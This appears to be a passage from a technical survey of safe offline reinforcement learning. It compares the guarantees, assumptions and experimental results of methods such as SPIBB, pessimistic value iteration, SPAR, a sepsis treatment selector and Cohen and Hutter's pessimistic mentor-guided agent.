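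When the baseline handles rare actions, the proof treats that stretch as part of one longer step, and the log records where such steps lead. The learner therefore doesn't need an accurate model of each rare action, but it does need a log produced by the baseline. Otherwise, the longer steps in the log would not match the ones the new policy will take.

Suppose the estimated rewards and transition probabilities of these longer steps are all within ε of the truth. Then the value in M̂ of any policy that copies the baseline on rare actions is within 2εV_max/(1 − γ) of its true value. The baseline is one such policy, and SPIBB returns the one with the highest value in M̂. The true value of SPIBB's output can therefore fall below the baseline's by at most the sum of the two policies' estimation errors, which gives the factor of 4.

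### The threshold that the theorem requires

Laroche and colleagues' first test is a grid of 25 squares on which the learner can move in four directions. Each move goes in the intended direction 75% of the time, and the learner earns a reward of 1 for reaching the far corner. The discount factor is 0.95. The baseline is worth 0.4 and the best policy 0.6. No return can exceed 1, so V_max is 1.

With δ = 0.05, the logarithm is 25.6 and the first term of ζ is 80 × √(51.2/N). To limit the loss to 0.1 without relying on any predicted improvement, N must be about 33 million. Even if M̂ predicted the full improvement of 0.2, ruling out a loss would take about 8 million observations of every action the learner is free to change.

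The paper's experiments use thresholds of 5, 10 and 20. At N = 20, the first term of ζ is 128, although performance can fall at most 0.4 below the baseline's.

About two thirds of the logarithm comes from 2^|X|, so for large problems the required threshold grows in proportion to the number of states. The term arises because the proof requires an accurate estimate of the distribution over all possible next states. Sharma and colleagues avoid it by averaging the returns that followed each action. On this grid, their bound would require about 300,000 observations per action for the same permitted loss, roughly a hundredth of what SPIBB requires.

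SPIBB nevertheless did well with its small thresholds. Laroche and colleagues generated 100,000 logs for each setting, trained a policy on each log, and averaged the performance of the worst 1% of policies. Ordinary reinforcement learning sometimes produced terrible policies even from large logs, because the baseline took some actions so rarely that they appeared only once or twice and looked good by luck. The relaxed variant of SPIBB stayed above the baseline throughout. The variant that the theorem covers fell slightly below the baseline only on the smallest logs with a low threshold. High-confidence policy improvement was also nearly safe, but it did best with δ = 0.9, a nominal confidence of 10%.

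The comparison also included a frequentist relative of the pessimistic agent, a planner that chooses the policy with the best worst case over all models close to M̂. It did worse than ordinary reinforcement learning. Its policies stayed in the middle of the grid, where the log had the most data and the worst case was mildest, regardless of where the goal was. The planner maximises worst-case value without reference to the baseline. Maximising the worst-case improvement over the baseline would address that fault, but the problem is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every large case efficiently. The result is evidence against one crude set of plausible models, but the experiment did not test a Bayesian posterior that has narrowed with experience.

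How much SPIBB helps depends on the baseline. In randomly generated problems with 50 states, a poor baseline was easy to improve on, and ordinary reinforcement learning beat SPIBB when there was little data. With a baseline close to optimal, only the SPIBB algorithms avoided serious losses in the worst 1% of runs.

These experiments are good evidence that a small threshold prevents common accidents in problems of this kind. But the researchers knew the true environment and could repeat the experiment 100,000 times. A hospital has one log and cannot look up the true value of a policy, so it would have to trust that its problem resembles the grid or collect enough data to use the theorem.

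### Soft-SPIBB and the flaw in its proof

A hard threshold treats an action with nine observations very differently from one with ten. Kimia Nadjahi, Romain Laroche and Rémi Tachet des Combes replaced it with a budget in *Safe Policy Improvement with Soft Baseline Bootstrapping* (2019). Each action has an error estimate e(s, a) that shrinks with the square root of its count, and the new policy must satisfy

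Σ_a e(s, a) × |π(a|s) − π_b(a|s)| ≤ ε

in every state. Suppose the errors of two actions are 0.5 and 2, and the budget ε is 0.5. Moving probability q from one action to the other costs 2.5q, so the learner may move at most 0.2. With more data the errors shrink and it may move more.

Nadjahi and colleagues presented the method as provably safe, but *Safe Policy Improvement Approaches and their Limitations* (Scholl, Dietrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the proof relies on an assumption that fails in very simple environments. The proof assumes that, on average, the error at the next state and action is less than 1/γ times the current error, which limits how fast uncertainty can grow along a trajectory.

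Their counterexample has one starting state with a single action, which leads to one of n final states with equal probability. If n is 4 and the log contains 100 visits to the starting state, each final state has about 25 visits. Error falls with the square root of the count, so it is about twice as large at each final state as at the start. At γ = 0.95, the assumption allows a factor of only about 1.05. With two final states, the assumption fails whenever γ exceeds 0.71. Scholl and colleagues also searched the random problems used by Nadjahi and colleagues. For discount factors above 0.6, they found no combination of baseline and log that satisfied the assumption everywhere.

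The counterexample invalidates the proof but does not show that Soft-SPIBB performs badly. Scholl and colleagues restored the guarantee by requiring the new policy to score at least as well as the baseline in every state, based on the average return that followed each action in the log. If those returns are independent, the policy loses at most εG_max/(1 − γ) with probability at least 1 − δ, where G_max bounds the size of any single return.

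When Scholl and colleagues tuned the repaired algorithm for performance on the random problems, the best settings were ε = 2 and δ = 1. With γ = 0.95, the theorem then limits the loss to 40 times G_max with a probability of at least zero, which is no guarantee. They conclude that useful bounds require huge amounts of data. In their experiments, the best performer in the SPIBB family was another modification, which lets the policy freely reduce the probability of uncertain actions and has no safety proof.

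### Subtracting a penalty based on the count

SPIBB restricts which policies the learner may choose. A second group of methods allows any policy but lowers the estimated value of poorly sampled actions, so the learner chooses one only if its estimate is much higher than the others. Suppose the demonstrated action has 400 observations and an estimated value of 0.5, and an alternative has 4 observations and an estimate of 0.8. Subtracting a penalty of one over the square root of the count gives scores of 0.45 and 0.30, so the learner keeps the demonstrated action. If the alternative still averages 0.8 after 25 observations, its score is 0.60 and the learner switches.

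Pessimistic value iteration applies such a penalty at every step of planning. Ying Jin, Zhuoran Yang and Zhaoran Wang analysed its general form in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* (2021). Paria Rashidinejad and colleagues studied the count-based version in *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021).

For any guess V at the values of the states, let

(TV)(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]

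be the expected reward for action a plus the discounted value of the next state s′, and let T̂ be the same calculation with frequencies from the log. With non-negative rewards and a penalty Γ, the algorithm finds values that satisfy

Q̂(s, a) = max{0, (T̂V̂)(s, a) − Γ(s, a)} and V̂(s) = max_a Q̂(s, a),

and its policy π̂ takes the action with the highest Q̂. The penalty is valid if, for every state and action, (T̂V̂)(s, a) is within Γ(s, a) of (TV̂)(s, a).

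A valid penalty makes V̂ a true lower bound on what the learner will get. Subtracting Γ cancels any overestimate in T̂V̂, so Q̂ is at most TV̂. Under the learner's own policy,

V̂(s) ≤ r(s, π̂(s)) + γE[V̂(s′)].

The same inequality holds at s′ and at every later state. Applying it repeatedly replaces the right-hand side with the discounted sum of the true rewards, which is the true value of π̂.

The penalty also cannot push the estimate too far down. Take any rival policy π. The learner chose the action with the highest score, so V̂(s) is at least the score of π's action. That score is at least (TV̂)(s, π(s)) − 2Γ(s, π(s)): one Γ for the possible underestimate in T̂V̂ and one for the deliberate subtraction. The rival's true value obeys V^π(s) = r(s, π(s)) + γE[V^π(s′)]. After subtraction the rewards cancel, leaving

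V^π(s) − V̂(s) ≤ 2Γ(s, π(s)) + γE[V^π(s′) − V̂(s′)].

Expanding the last term in the same way at each later state, and using the fact that V̂ is no higher than the true value of π̂, gives

V^π(s) − V^π̂(s) ≤ 2E_π[Σ_t γ^t Γ(s_t, a_t)].

The expectation is taken over the rival's path, not the learner's. The learner may have considered thousands of badly sampled actions, but their penalties enter the bound only if the rival would take them. If the rival is the baseline, the log contains its usual states and actions, so the penalties along its path shrink as the log grows. If the rival is a better policy whose actions also appear often in the log, the learner must do nearly as well as that policy too. The bound guarantees little relative to a rival that the log does not cover.

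For values between 0 and V_max, a standard inequality for averages gives

Γ(s, a) = V_max × √(log(2|X||A|/δ)/(2N(s, a))),

where N(s, a) is the count. This holds for a V̂ fixed in advance, so proofs need a further step, such as using a fresh batch of data for each round of planning. Without that correction, the penalty on the 25-square grid is 2.04/√N. Limiting the loss against the baseline to 0.1 would take about 660,000 observations of each action along the baseline's path.

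The penalties that perform well in practice are much smaller. Laroche and colleagues tested RaMDP, which subtracts a penalty of the same form, κ/√N, from the estimated reward. On their grid it did very well on average with κ = 0.003, nearly 700 times smaller than the valid figure, though some policies from small logs were catastrophic. At 0.002 it behaved like ordinary reinforcement learning, and at 0.004 its policies ignored the goal. Scholl and colleagues tuned κ to 0.05 on the random problems and to 2 on a game in which a boat drifts towards a waterfall. The best SPIBB thresholds for the same two tasks were 10 and 7, so a threshold may transfer more easily between problems than κ.

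A penalty can depend on more than the count. DUIPI, another method in Scholl and colleagues' comparison, estimates the variance of each action value and subtracts ξ standard deviations from the value. If the errors were normal and the variances right, the true value would exceed the lowered estimate only 54% and 69% of the time at the tuned ξ settings of 0.1 and 0.5. DUIPI also sometimes chose actions that had never appeared in the log. Scholl and colleagues had to forbid such actions wherever possible, which greatly improved the results. Subtracting uncertainty protects the learner only if the uncertainty estimate is large where data are missing.

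### Disagreement among critics

Counts stop working when states contain continuous measurements, because the learner never sees exactly the same state twice. Laroche and colleagues replaced the count with the sum of the current state's similarities to logged states where the same action was taken. On a simulated helicopter task, deep Q-learning without this safeguard did worse than the baseline. Once the threshold reached 8, their neural version of SPIBB beat the baseline even on the average of its worst 10% of runs. The tabular theorem does not cover this method, and a sensible similarity measure is harder to choose for images or patient records.

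The more common substitute is an ensemble of critics. The designer trains several networks on the same log from different random starting weights and scores an action by

Q_LCB(s, a) = μ(s, a) − λσ(s, a),

where μ is the mean of their estimates, σ is the standard deviation and λ sets the caution. The networks tend to agree where the log constrains them and to differ elsewhere, so σ stands in for the penalty Γ.

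Suppose five critics value the demonstrated action at 10, 11, 9, 10 and 10, and an alternative at 14, 6, 20, 8 and 12. The means are 10 and 12, and the standard deviations are 0.63 and 4.90. The learner scores each action by its mean minus λ times its standard deviation and takes the one with the higher score. With λ = 0, it takes the alternative. With λ = 0.5, the scores are 9.7 and 9.6, so it takes the demonstrated action. With λ = 2, the scores are 8.7 and 2.2, and it makes the same choice by a wider margin.

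If σ were large enough at every state and action, the argument about valid penalties would apply here too. Training doesn't ensure this, because networks trained on the same data can make the same mistake. In practice, λ is a tuning parameter with no associated confidence level.

### SPAR

*SPAR* (Zhao, Pan and colleagues, 2026) builds the full deviation rule from these parts. It first trains a network to imitate the logged actions, then freezes it. It also trains and freezes an ensemble of critics, using only actions from the log. The imitation network supplies the demonstrated action, and *SPAR* scores any replacement by μ − λσ.

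A second network learns corrections to the imitated action. For each logged action, the correction is the difference between the demonstrator's action and the imitation network's. Training gives more weight to corrections that the critics score highly.

The main version of SPAR then generates several candidate corrections, scores them, and trains the network towards a weighted average of the better ones. The learner therefore stays among corrections that resemble those in the data. Following the critics' gradient directly can instead lead to actions that are unlike any in the log and whose values the critics overestimate. On one task, Zhao and colleagues measured how far generated actions lay from the logged ones. At the 95th percentile, the distance was 0.98 times the dataset's own for SPAR and 6.32 times for a variant that followed the gradient.

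When the system acts, a gate compares the best candidate with the imitated action. It accepts the candidate only if the candidate's score exceeds the imitated action's by more than 0.0001 and by more than 1% of the size of the imitated action's score. Otherwise, the system takes the imitated action. For example, if the imitated action scores 50, the candidate must score above 50.5. The 0.0001 threshold matters only when the imitated action's score is between -0.01 and 0.01.

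This gate is more permissive than the general deviation rule because it lowers the estimates of both actions. Suppose the imitated action has a mean of 10 and a standard deviation of 6, and the candidate has a mean of 9.5 and a standard deviation of 2. With λ = 0.5, their scores are 7 and 8.5, so the gate accepts the candidate even though the critics' mean estimate for it is lower. The general rule would reject the candidate because its score of 8.5 is below the imitated action's mean of 10. SPAR therefore departs more easily when its estimate of the demonstrated action is uncertain, which is undesirable if the demonstrator is reliable.

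Zhao and colleagues tested SPAR on D4RL, a standard set of simulated control tasks with fixed logs. A score of 0 corresponds to random behaviour and 100 to an expert. On Pen-Cloned, in which a robot hand manipulates a pen, SPAR scored 76.2 and the imitation network alone 50.4. They then removed the gate or changed the uncertainty penalty on four of the tasks:

| Task | Imitation alone | No penalty (λ = 0) | No gate | Full system (λ = 0.5) | Large penalty (λ = 2) |
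|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pen-Cloned | 50.4 | 39.2 | 61.6 | 76.2 | 73.0 |
| AntMaze, large maze | 20 | 55.0 | 60.0 | 71.0 | 60.0 |
| Hopper, mixed-quality log | 42.9 | 55.2 | 49.5 | 101.9 | 93.2 |
| HalfCheetah, partly expert log | 63.1 | 91.3 | 96.1 | 97.0 | 96.5 |

On Pen-Cloned, removing the penalty (λ = 0) took the score below that of plain imitation. The gate was still in place, but it compared only average estimates and so accepted overestimated corrections. Removing the gate but keeping the penalty lowered the score less, and it stayed above that of imitation. On Hopper, removing the gate lowered the score more than removing the penalty did. On HalfCheetah, whose log covers the useful actions well, removing either one made little difference.

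A penalty that is too large also lowers reward, most clearly in the maze, where the score fell from 71.0 to 60.0. The main results average only three training runs. On Pen-Cloned, the standard deviation between runs was 3.5, so the drop from 76.2 to 73.0 could be noise.

A simpler version of SPAR shows that the gate can fail. This version produces one correction per state and follows the critics' gradient. It did well on logs of mixed quality and had the best Hopper score in the table. But it scored 0.1 on Pen-Cloned, and 0.0 on the Walker2d task with a partly expert log, where the imitation network alone scored 109.7.

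Zhao and colleagues explain that these logs contain several distinct good corrections, and that a network with a single output averages them into an action that matches none of them. A rejected correction would have left the imitated action in place, so the gate must have accepted many of these bad corrections. The critics must therefore have assigned them higher values than the imitated actions, even after the penalty.

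Zhao and colleagues prove that SPAR's search near the imitated action needs fewer samples than a search over all actions. They also limit how far an average of two generated corrections can stray from the set of corrections the network can produce. Neither result bounds the chance that the system does worse than its baseline. They list stronger guarantees as future work and say that performance depends on the quality of the imitation network and on reliable conservative value estimates.

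### Choosing among treatments that clinicians might give

*Evaluable Language-Model Treatment Policies for Sepsis Resuscitation via Offline Value-Guided Selection* (Pei, Bo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same design to patient records. A language model proposes treatments for sepsis, and critics choose among them. Every four hours the system picks one of 25 actions, each combining one of five levels of intravenous fluid with one of five levels of vasopressor, a drug that raises blood pressure.

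The language model, trained on clinicians' recorded decisions, assigns a probability to each action, and the system draws eight proposals from these probabilities. Three critics, each with two outputs, estimate the long-run result of each proposal. The system averages the first outputs across the critics, does the same for the second outputs, and takes the lower average as its value estimate. The minimum of two numbers equals their mean minus one standard deviation, so this is the ensemble formula with two members and λ = 1.

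The system also sets aside proposals for which the gap between the two averages exceeds a cut-off, then takes the highest-valued proposal that remains. If all eight exceed the cut-off, it considers all eight. It has no rule for handing the decision to a clinician when the critics disagree, and no margin by which a proposal must beat the usual treatment.

The limited number of draws keeps the method near clinical practice. A treatment that the language model proposes 1% of the time can be chosen at most 7.7% of the time, however highly the critics value it, and a treatment with zero probability can never be chosen. But a treatment that the model considers plausible may still be rare among similar patients in the records, and Pei and colleagues say that the method does not guarantee enough data for every choice.

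They evaluated the system on the records of 500 patients held out of training, scoring survival as 1 and death as −1, with discounting. Their main method combines a fitted model of outcomes with a reweighting of the recorded treatments. It estimated a value of 0.881 for the system and 0.667 for the clinicians, a difference of 0.214 (95% interval 0.091 to 0.300). The fitted model alone also gave the system a higher value, 0.685 against 0.567.

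The filter's contribution is harder to judge. Without it, the main estimate was 1.022, which is impossible because no outcome is worth more than 1. The filter brought that estimate below 1 and narrowed its interval, but the estimate from the fitted model rose only from 0.678 to 0.685. The filter may have made the policy easier to evaluate without making it better for patients.

The main estimate is fragile in other ways. The language model alone, which only imitates clinicians, had an estimated value of −0.108, with an interval from −0.367 to 1.411. For the full system, the evaluation had to cap nearly half of the weights used to correct for differences from the clinicians' choices. At a second hospital, with 571 patients and critics retrained on local data, the estimated advantage was 0.058, with an interval from −0.043 to 0.172, so the system may have been no better than the clinicians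 there. Pei and colleagues say the system needs a prospective study before any clinical use.

They also say plainly that the critics' disagreement is a signal for ranking proposals, not a calibrated measure of uncertainty or "a clinical-safety probability". They set the cut-off at the 75th percentile of the gap between the critics' two outputs on recorded treatments, so about a quarter of the clinicians' own decisions in that sample would fail the test. The two outputs also learn from the same targets, so a small gap can mean that both have learned the same error.

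## What each guarantee assumes and what its probability means

The precedent theorem's guarantee has a frequentist form, even though the agent uses a prior at every step. Cohen and Hutter fix the true environment μ and bound the probability, over everything the agent might observe in μ, that the agent is the first to cause the event E. They do not average over possible environments. A Bayesian guarantee would average over them using the agent's prior, and would persuade only people who share that prior.

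### A confidence set built from a posterior

The maximal inequality behind the theorem limits how often the true model's weight falls far below its starting value. The same fact can be restated as a fact about sets of models. Choose a small δ, and after each observation keep every model ν whose posterior weight exceeds δ times its own prior weight:

C_t = {ν : w(ν | h_t) > δ·w(ν)}.

The true model drops out of C_t only if its weight falls to δ times its prior weight or lower, and the chance of that ever happening is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, C_t contains the true model at every step.

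Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove this for any family of distributions whose posterior can be computed, provided that the prior gives every hypothesis nonzero weight. The result is a confidence sequence, a series of sets that all contain the truth simultaneously with the stated probability. An analyst may therefore check the sets after each observation and stop at any time. In one simulation, they drew from an urn of 650 green and 350 red balls. After 61 draws, the 95% sets for the two colours no longer overlapped, so they could stop and conclude that green was in the majority.

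The prior in this construction does not have to represent anyone's beliefs, which is why Waudby-Smith and Ramdas call it a "working" prior. If it puts almost no weight near the truth, the sets are wider but still valid.

Allowing for continual checking lowers the bound. For the coin that came up heads ten times in a row, a uniform prior gave a 95% credible bound of 0.762, and the ordinary confidence bound was 0.741. The confidence sequence keeps every p for which the posterior density, 11p¹⁰, exceeds 0.05, so its lower end is 0.583.

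To prove the precedent theorem, let μ_E again be the model that matches μ until E happens and gives zero reward afterwards, and set δ = (1 − β)/w(μ_E). Until E happens, the ratio of posterior to prior weight is the same for μ and μ_E. As long as μ is in C_t, μ_E therefore has a posterior weight above δ·w(μ_E) = 1 − β, so it is in the agent's top set. The failure probability is at most δ.

If the agent took its minimum over C_t, the failure probability would be δ for every event, however long its description, but the agent would ask its mentor at every step. For each available action, the class contains a model that matches μ until the agent takes that action at this exact point in its history, and then gives zero reward forever. Such a model fits the observations so far as well as μ does, so it stays in C_t whenever μ does, and every action would have a worst case of zero. The agent can act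 on its own only because the prior gives most of these models so little weight that they fall outside the top set.

### Probability about the truth, given the data

As with the coin, a credible region's probability is the chance that the region contains the truth given the one log observed, while a confidence region's is how often the procedure would capture the truth over repeated logs. *Beyond Confidence Regions* (Petrik and Russell, 2019) compared the two. Each method had to produce a policy and a safe return estimate from a fixed log, and the policy's true return should meet or exceed that estimate with 95% probability.

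Both methods surround the estimated transition probabilities with a set of alternatives and plan for the worst of them. The size of the set is a radius, measured by adding up the absolute differences between two probability distributions, so that 2 is the maximum. The distribution-free set uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds whatever the true distribution is, and has radius

√((2/n) log(SA·2^S/δ))

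for an action with n records, in a problem with S states and A actions. The credible set has no such formula. Petrik and Russell draw 1,000 samples from the posterior and take the smallest radius that leaves out less than δ/(SA) of them.

In one of their examples, three possible next states appear 3, 2 and 5 times in ten records. At 90% confidence the Hoeffding radius is 1.05, which is wide enough to include a model in which the third state never occurs, even though it appears five times in the records. With a uniform prior, the credible radius is roughly 0.6, and every model in the set gives the third state a probability of about 0.15 or more.

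In the first test, one action led to five states worth 1 to 5, and the researchers simulated 200 logs of each size. A 95% guarantee allows the estimate to be too high in 5% of logs. The Hoeffding and credible estimates were never too high, so both were more cautious than necessary, though the credible estimate was less cautious than the Hoeffding one.

The guarantee of RSVF, Petrik and Russell's own method, failed at exactly the permitted 5% rate. RSVF drops the requirement that the set contain the true model, because a planner needs a lower bound only on the average value of the next state under the value function it is using. A Bayesian treats that function as fixed once the log is given, so a low posterior quantile of the average is enough. A frequentist cannot directly do the same, because the log is random and the planner computes its value function from it. A standard confidence region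 handles this by giving bounds that hold for every value function at once. The Bayesian approach therefore has an advantage here even when the prior carries little information.

On RiverSwim, a small standard test problem, credible regions with a uniform prior were only slightly tighter than the Hoeffding sets, and RSVF was much tighter than both. Credible regions did better on a second problem, controlling a growing population, because the prior contained the right growth equation. On a version of this problem with an invasive species, Russel and Petrik (2018), in *Tight Bayesian Ambiguity Sets for Robust MDPs*, found that RSVF's bounds were tighter than the credible regions' by almost a factor of two. None of the cautious methods overestimated the return on either full problem, so even RSVF was more cautious than it needed to be.

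These tests favour the Bayesian in their choice of prior. In the single-action problems the simulated truth came from the prior, and in the population problem the prior had the right equation. The tests therefore measure the benefit of a good prior and provide little evidence about the harm a bad one would do.

### Methods that mix the two

Frequentists can be pessimistic about world models as well. Uehara and Sun (2021), in *Pessimistic Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning under Partial Coverage*, use the log to restrict a class of models to the plausible ones, then choose the policy with the highest worst-case value among those. If the class contains the true model, this algorithm, CPPO, can compete with any rival policy for which the ratio

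C = max d(s, a)/ρ(s, a)

is finite. Here d is the share of the rival's time spent on action a in state s, and ρ is that pair's share of the log. A rival that spends 1% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.001% of the log has a ratio of at least 1,000, and a larger ratio means that CPPO needs more data.

The same paper contains a Bayesian algorithm, PS-PO, which repeatedly draws a model from the posterior and slightly improves the policy in that model. PS-PO is easier to compute because it needs no explicit pessimism, but Uehara and Sun's guarantee for it holds only on average over environments drawn from the prior, not in the worst case. PS-PO may therefore do badly in an environment with low prior probability without violating the theorem.

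SOReL also averages over a posterior, but its theorem is frequentist. Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025), in *SOReL and TOReL*, learn a posterior over environments from the log and train a policy for the highest average return across it. Let I_π be the average information lost, along policy π's path, when a model from the posterior stands in for the truth, and let R_max be the largest possible regret. Then

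regret ≤ 2R_max · sup_π √(1 − exp(−I_π/(1 − γ))).

For models with d parameters and N records, the expected regret over random logs shrinks at least as fast as √(d/N) once N is large enough. However, with γ = 0.99, the first bound guarantees regret below a tenth of R_max only if I_π is at most 0.000025 for every policy, including policies that visit places the log hardly covers.

Fellows and colleagues do not use this bound to decide when to deploy, because it protects against the worst environment and the constants in its rate depend on the unknown truth. Instead, they estimate regret as the best return in the log minus the median return the policy earns in models sampled from the posterior. In five simulated tasks, the estimate followed the true regret well. In one of them, a running robot, the policy that collected the data averaged a return of about 1,800 and SOReL's policy earned almost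 2,500. The median is still not a lower bound, because half of the predicted returns lie below it even if the posterior is exactly right.

*Bayesian Conservative Policy Optimization (BCPO)* (Chatterjee, 2026) scores an action by the posterior mean of its value minus a multiple of the posterior standard deviation, and penalises policies that stray from an imitation of the demonstrator. For problems with finitely many states, Chatterjee states that the pessimistic values lie below the true ones with probability at least 1 − δ. This probability is over the log, so the claim is frequentist.

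The proof, though, assumes that the posterior mean approaches the true transition probabilities at a rate set by α₀ + n, where n is the number of real records and α₀ is the number of imaginary records the prior is equivalent to. This is reasonable if the true probabilities are drawn at random from the prior, but it can fail badly if they are fixed.

Suppose a prior worth 1,000 imaginary records gives the first of two next states a probability of 90%, but the true probability is 10%. After 100 real records in the true proportions, the posterior mean is still 83%. The estimated and true distributions differ by 1.45, on the scale that runs to 2. With 100 state-action pairs and δ = 0.05, BCPO allows for an error of only 0.12. The theorem therefore requires a prior that is weak or roughly right.

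In a grid world, BCPO averaged 0.63, against 0.32 for imitation. A neural version, trained on 3,030 records of a pole-balancing task, did well at first but ended at 200.5, while plain imitation scored 499.7.

The labels "Bayesian" and "frequentist" can thus describe either a method's calculations or its guarantee:

| Method | Where the caution applies | Source of the uncertainty estimate | What the guarantee's probability ranges over |
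|---|---|---|---|
| Pessimistic agent (Cohen and Hutter) | world models | posterior | experience in one fixed environment |
| RSVF (Petrik and Russell) | world models | posterior | possible truths, given the log |
| CPPO (Uehara and Sun) | world models | fit to the log | logs from one fixed environment |
| PS-PO (Uehara and Sun) | no explicit caution | posterior | logs and environments, weighted by the prior |
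| SOReL (Fellows and colleagues) | no explicit caution | posterior | logs from one fixed environment |
| BCPO (Chatterjee) | values | posterior | logs from one fixed environment, if the prior is weak or right |
| Pessimistic value iteration | values | counts | logs from one fixed environment |
| SPIBB | rarely logged actions | counts | logs from one fixed environment |
| SPAR | values | disagreement among critics | no such guarantee |

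### The assumptions side by side

The precedent theorem and the usual lower-confidence-bound theorems both concern a fixed truth, so the useful comparison is between what each assumes about that truth and about the data.

| | Pessimistic agent with a mentor | Lower confidence bounds from a log |
|---|---|---|
| Hypotheses | The class contains the true environment | The class can represent the values or transitions that the algorithm has to learn |
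| Evidence | The prior gives enough weight to μ_E | The log covers the policy that the learner hopes to match |
| Structure | For each harmful E, the class contains the model that is the "same until E" | The records show what each action does, whoever chose it |
| Noise | Each world model supplies its own | The penalty is at least as large as the real error |

The pessimistic agent's safety theorem does not require an assumption like coverage, and it allows observations to depend on one another in any way that some model in the class describes. The log-based methods need neither a prior nor a model of catastrophe.

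### When the posterior is confident and wrong

The first case is a hypothesis class that does not contain the truth. Suppose the demonstrated action succeeds 85% of the time and an alternative succeeds 80% of the time, but the learner's only two hypotheses about the alternative are 50% and 90%, with equal prior weight. In 100 trials, the alternative succeeds 80 times. Each success multiplies the odds for 90% by 1.8, and each failure divides them by 5. After all 100 trials, the odds are about 2.8 million to one in favor of 90%.

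The learner is now almost certain, wrongly, that the alternative is better than the demonstrator. Pessimism does not help, because even at β = 0.999999 the top set contains only the 90% hypothesis. More trials will typically increase the learner's mistaken confidence, since Bayes' rule shifts weight to the hypothesis whose predictions are closest to the truth, and here that hypothesis overstates the success rate. A frequentist who assumes only independent trials with a constant success rate gets a 95% lower bound of about 0.72 and stays with the demonstrator.

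In a model of investment, Easley, Kolumbus and Tardos (2025, *Markets with Heterogeneous Agents*) prove that a Bayesian investor with finitely many hypotheses, one of them true, has an expected regret that stays constant however long the market runs. If none of the hypotheses is true, regret grows in proportion to time, and a competitor using a method designed for low regret in any environment eventually holds all the wealth.

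A small error in a probability estimate can compound into a large loss. An investor who settles on 51% for an event with a true probability of 50% loses about 0.0002 in log wealth per round relative to someone who knows the true probability, and after 10,000 rounds typically has about 14% of that person's wealth. Easley and colleagues propose running a robust algorithm alongside the Bayesian one and switching to it if the Bayesian one falls too far behind. That suits a market with many small bets, but someone worried about a single irreversible harm cannot wait for losses to accumulate.

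A class can also contain the truth but give it too little weight. The confidence sequence then becomes wider and remains valid, but the precedent theorem can lose its intended guarantee because the designers choose β in advance. In the earlier numerical example, the failure bound of 0.05 assumed that w(μ_E) was 10⁻⁵. If the weight is actually 10⁻⁸, the same β gives a bound of 50, and no data from before E can reveal the mistake.

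The closure assumption is less familiar, and it can fail even when realizability holds perfectly. An agent whose only hypothesis is the true environment has a prior weight of 1 on the truth. It will still cause E as soon as doing so raises its expected reward, because no model in its class predicts that E ends badly. A pessimistic agent's protection against unprecedented events comes entirely from false models. Cohen and Hutter note that their theorem extends to any class that contains a "same until E" version of each of its models, for every E in some chosen set. A class built only from realistic simulations of normal operation may contain none of these versions.

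### When the log misleads the bound

Uehara and Sun make the usual assumption that each next state in the log depends only on the recorded state and action. Hospital records can violate this if doctors act on something they do not write down. Suppose half of 10,000 patients have a severe form of an illness, and the log does not record which. A drug lowers survival from 90% to 85% in mild cases and from 50% to 45% in severe ones. Doctors give it to 80% of mild patients and 20% of severe ones.

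In the log, 77% of treated patients survive, compared with 58% of untreated patients. The drug appears to raise survival by 19 percentage points, but it actually lowers it by 5. The standard error for the treated group is about 0.6 points, so the treated survival rate stays well above the untreated rate even after subtracting ten standard errors.

The pessimistic agent still faces part of this problem. In Cohen and Hutter's setting, the environment must respond to an action in the same way whether the agent or the mentor chose it. A mentor who sees more than the agent does can break that assumption.

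The noise bound can be wrong even when the average is right. Suppose 1,000 hourly records come from ten patients, and each patient's 100 records all carry the same error. The log contains only ten independent observations. A formula that treats all 1,000 records as independent gives a standard error ten times too small, so subtracting 2.5 of these standard errors lowers the estimate by only a quarter of the true standard error. If the errors are normal, the supposed lower bound lies above the true value about 40% of the time.

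Poor coverage does less harm, because a learner with a valid penalty still does about as well as the policies the log covers. SOReL has no penalty, so its bound requires an accurate posterior along every policy's path. Fellows and colleagues therefore used logs with poor, medium and expert behaviour in their harder tasks.

The last assumption concerns the class of functions that a critic can represent. Many value-based methods require more than that the class contain the true values. They also require what Uehara and Sun call Bellman completeness, meaning that for any function in the class, the reward plus the discounted next value computed from that function must also be in the class.

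Otherwise, the critic's values can diverge, as a standard two-state example shows. All rewards are zero, the first state leads to the second, and the second leads to itself. The critic has one adjustable number w and values the states at w and 2w. The true values are zero, so w = 0 is correct. But if the algorithm starts from another w and repeatedly fits the critic by least squares to equal amounts of data from both states, each round multiplies w by 1.2γ. With γ = 0.95 that factor is 1.14, and an initial w of 1 grows to about 490,000 in 100 rounds. Both states have plenty of data, so a penalty based on counts would stay small.

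In this example, a class with only the zero function is complete, but adding the other functions makes it incomplete. CPPO avoids the completeness assumption by working with models. It assumes instead that the true transition probabilities lie in its model class, which Uehara and Sun acknowledge is usually considered a stronger assumption than the corresponding one about values.

### Hypotheses that leave part of the world open

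Infra-Bayesianism, a theory Vanessa Kosoy developed with Alexander Appel, addresses the case in which no hypothesis can describe the whole world. A hypothesis can be a set of probability distributions, such as all those in which an action succeeds between 40% and 80% of the time, however the rate varies within that range. The agent judges a policy by its worst expected value over the set. The theory assumes that the truth fits one of these partial descriptions, which is much easier than matching a complete one.

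The agent does not assign probabilities within such a set. Theorists call this Knightian uncertainty. The agent can also have ordinary uncertainty, assigning weights to different sets.

A worst case computed after an observation can conflict with the plan made before it. Suppose a plan earns 1 if a signal is red, and the probability of red is 0.9 under description A and 0.2 under description B. The signal turns out to be green. An infra-Bayesian agent still counts the plan's expected earnings from red under each description. If an action would now earn x under A and y under B, the agent compares 0.9 + 0.1x with 0.2 + 0.8y. The second number is lower whenever y is below 0.875, so the agent mainly protects itself against B, as it would have planned to do before seeing the signal.

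Infra-Bayesianism resembles Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent, as Cohen remarked to Kosoy in an online exchange. After reading some of the pessimism paper, Kosoy thought the two ideas were very different, because Cohen used pessimism to avoid traps and assumed realizability, while infra-Bayesianism dealt with non-realizability and was largely separate from the problem of traps. Cohen agreed that the pessimism theorems assumed realizability, but pointed out that the two rules for choosing actions were similar regardless of what was proved about them. Kosoy granted that both maximise a worst case and that there might be a way to merge them. Neither set of results shows what a merged theory would have to show, that an agent avoids unprecedented harm when its model class contains only partial descriptions of the world.

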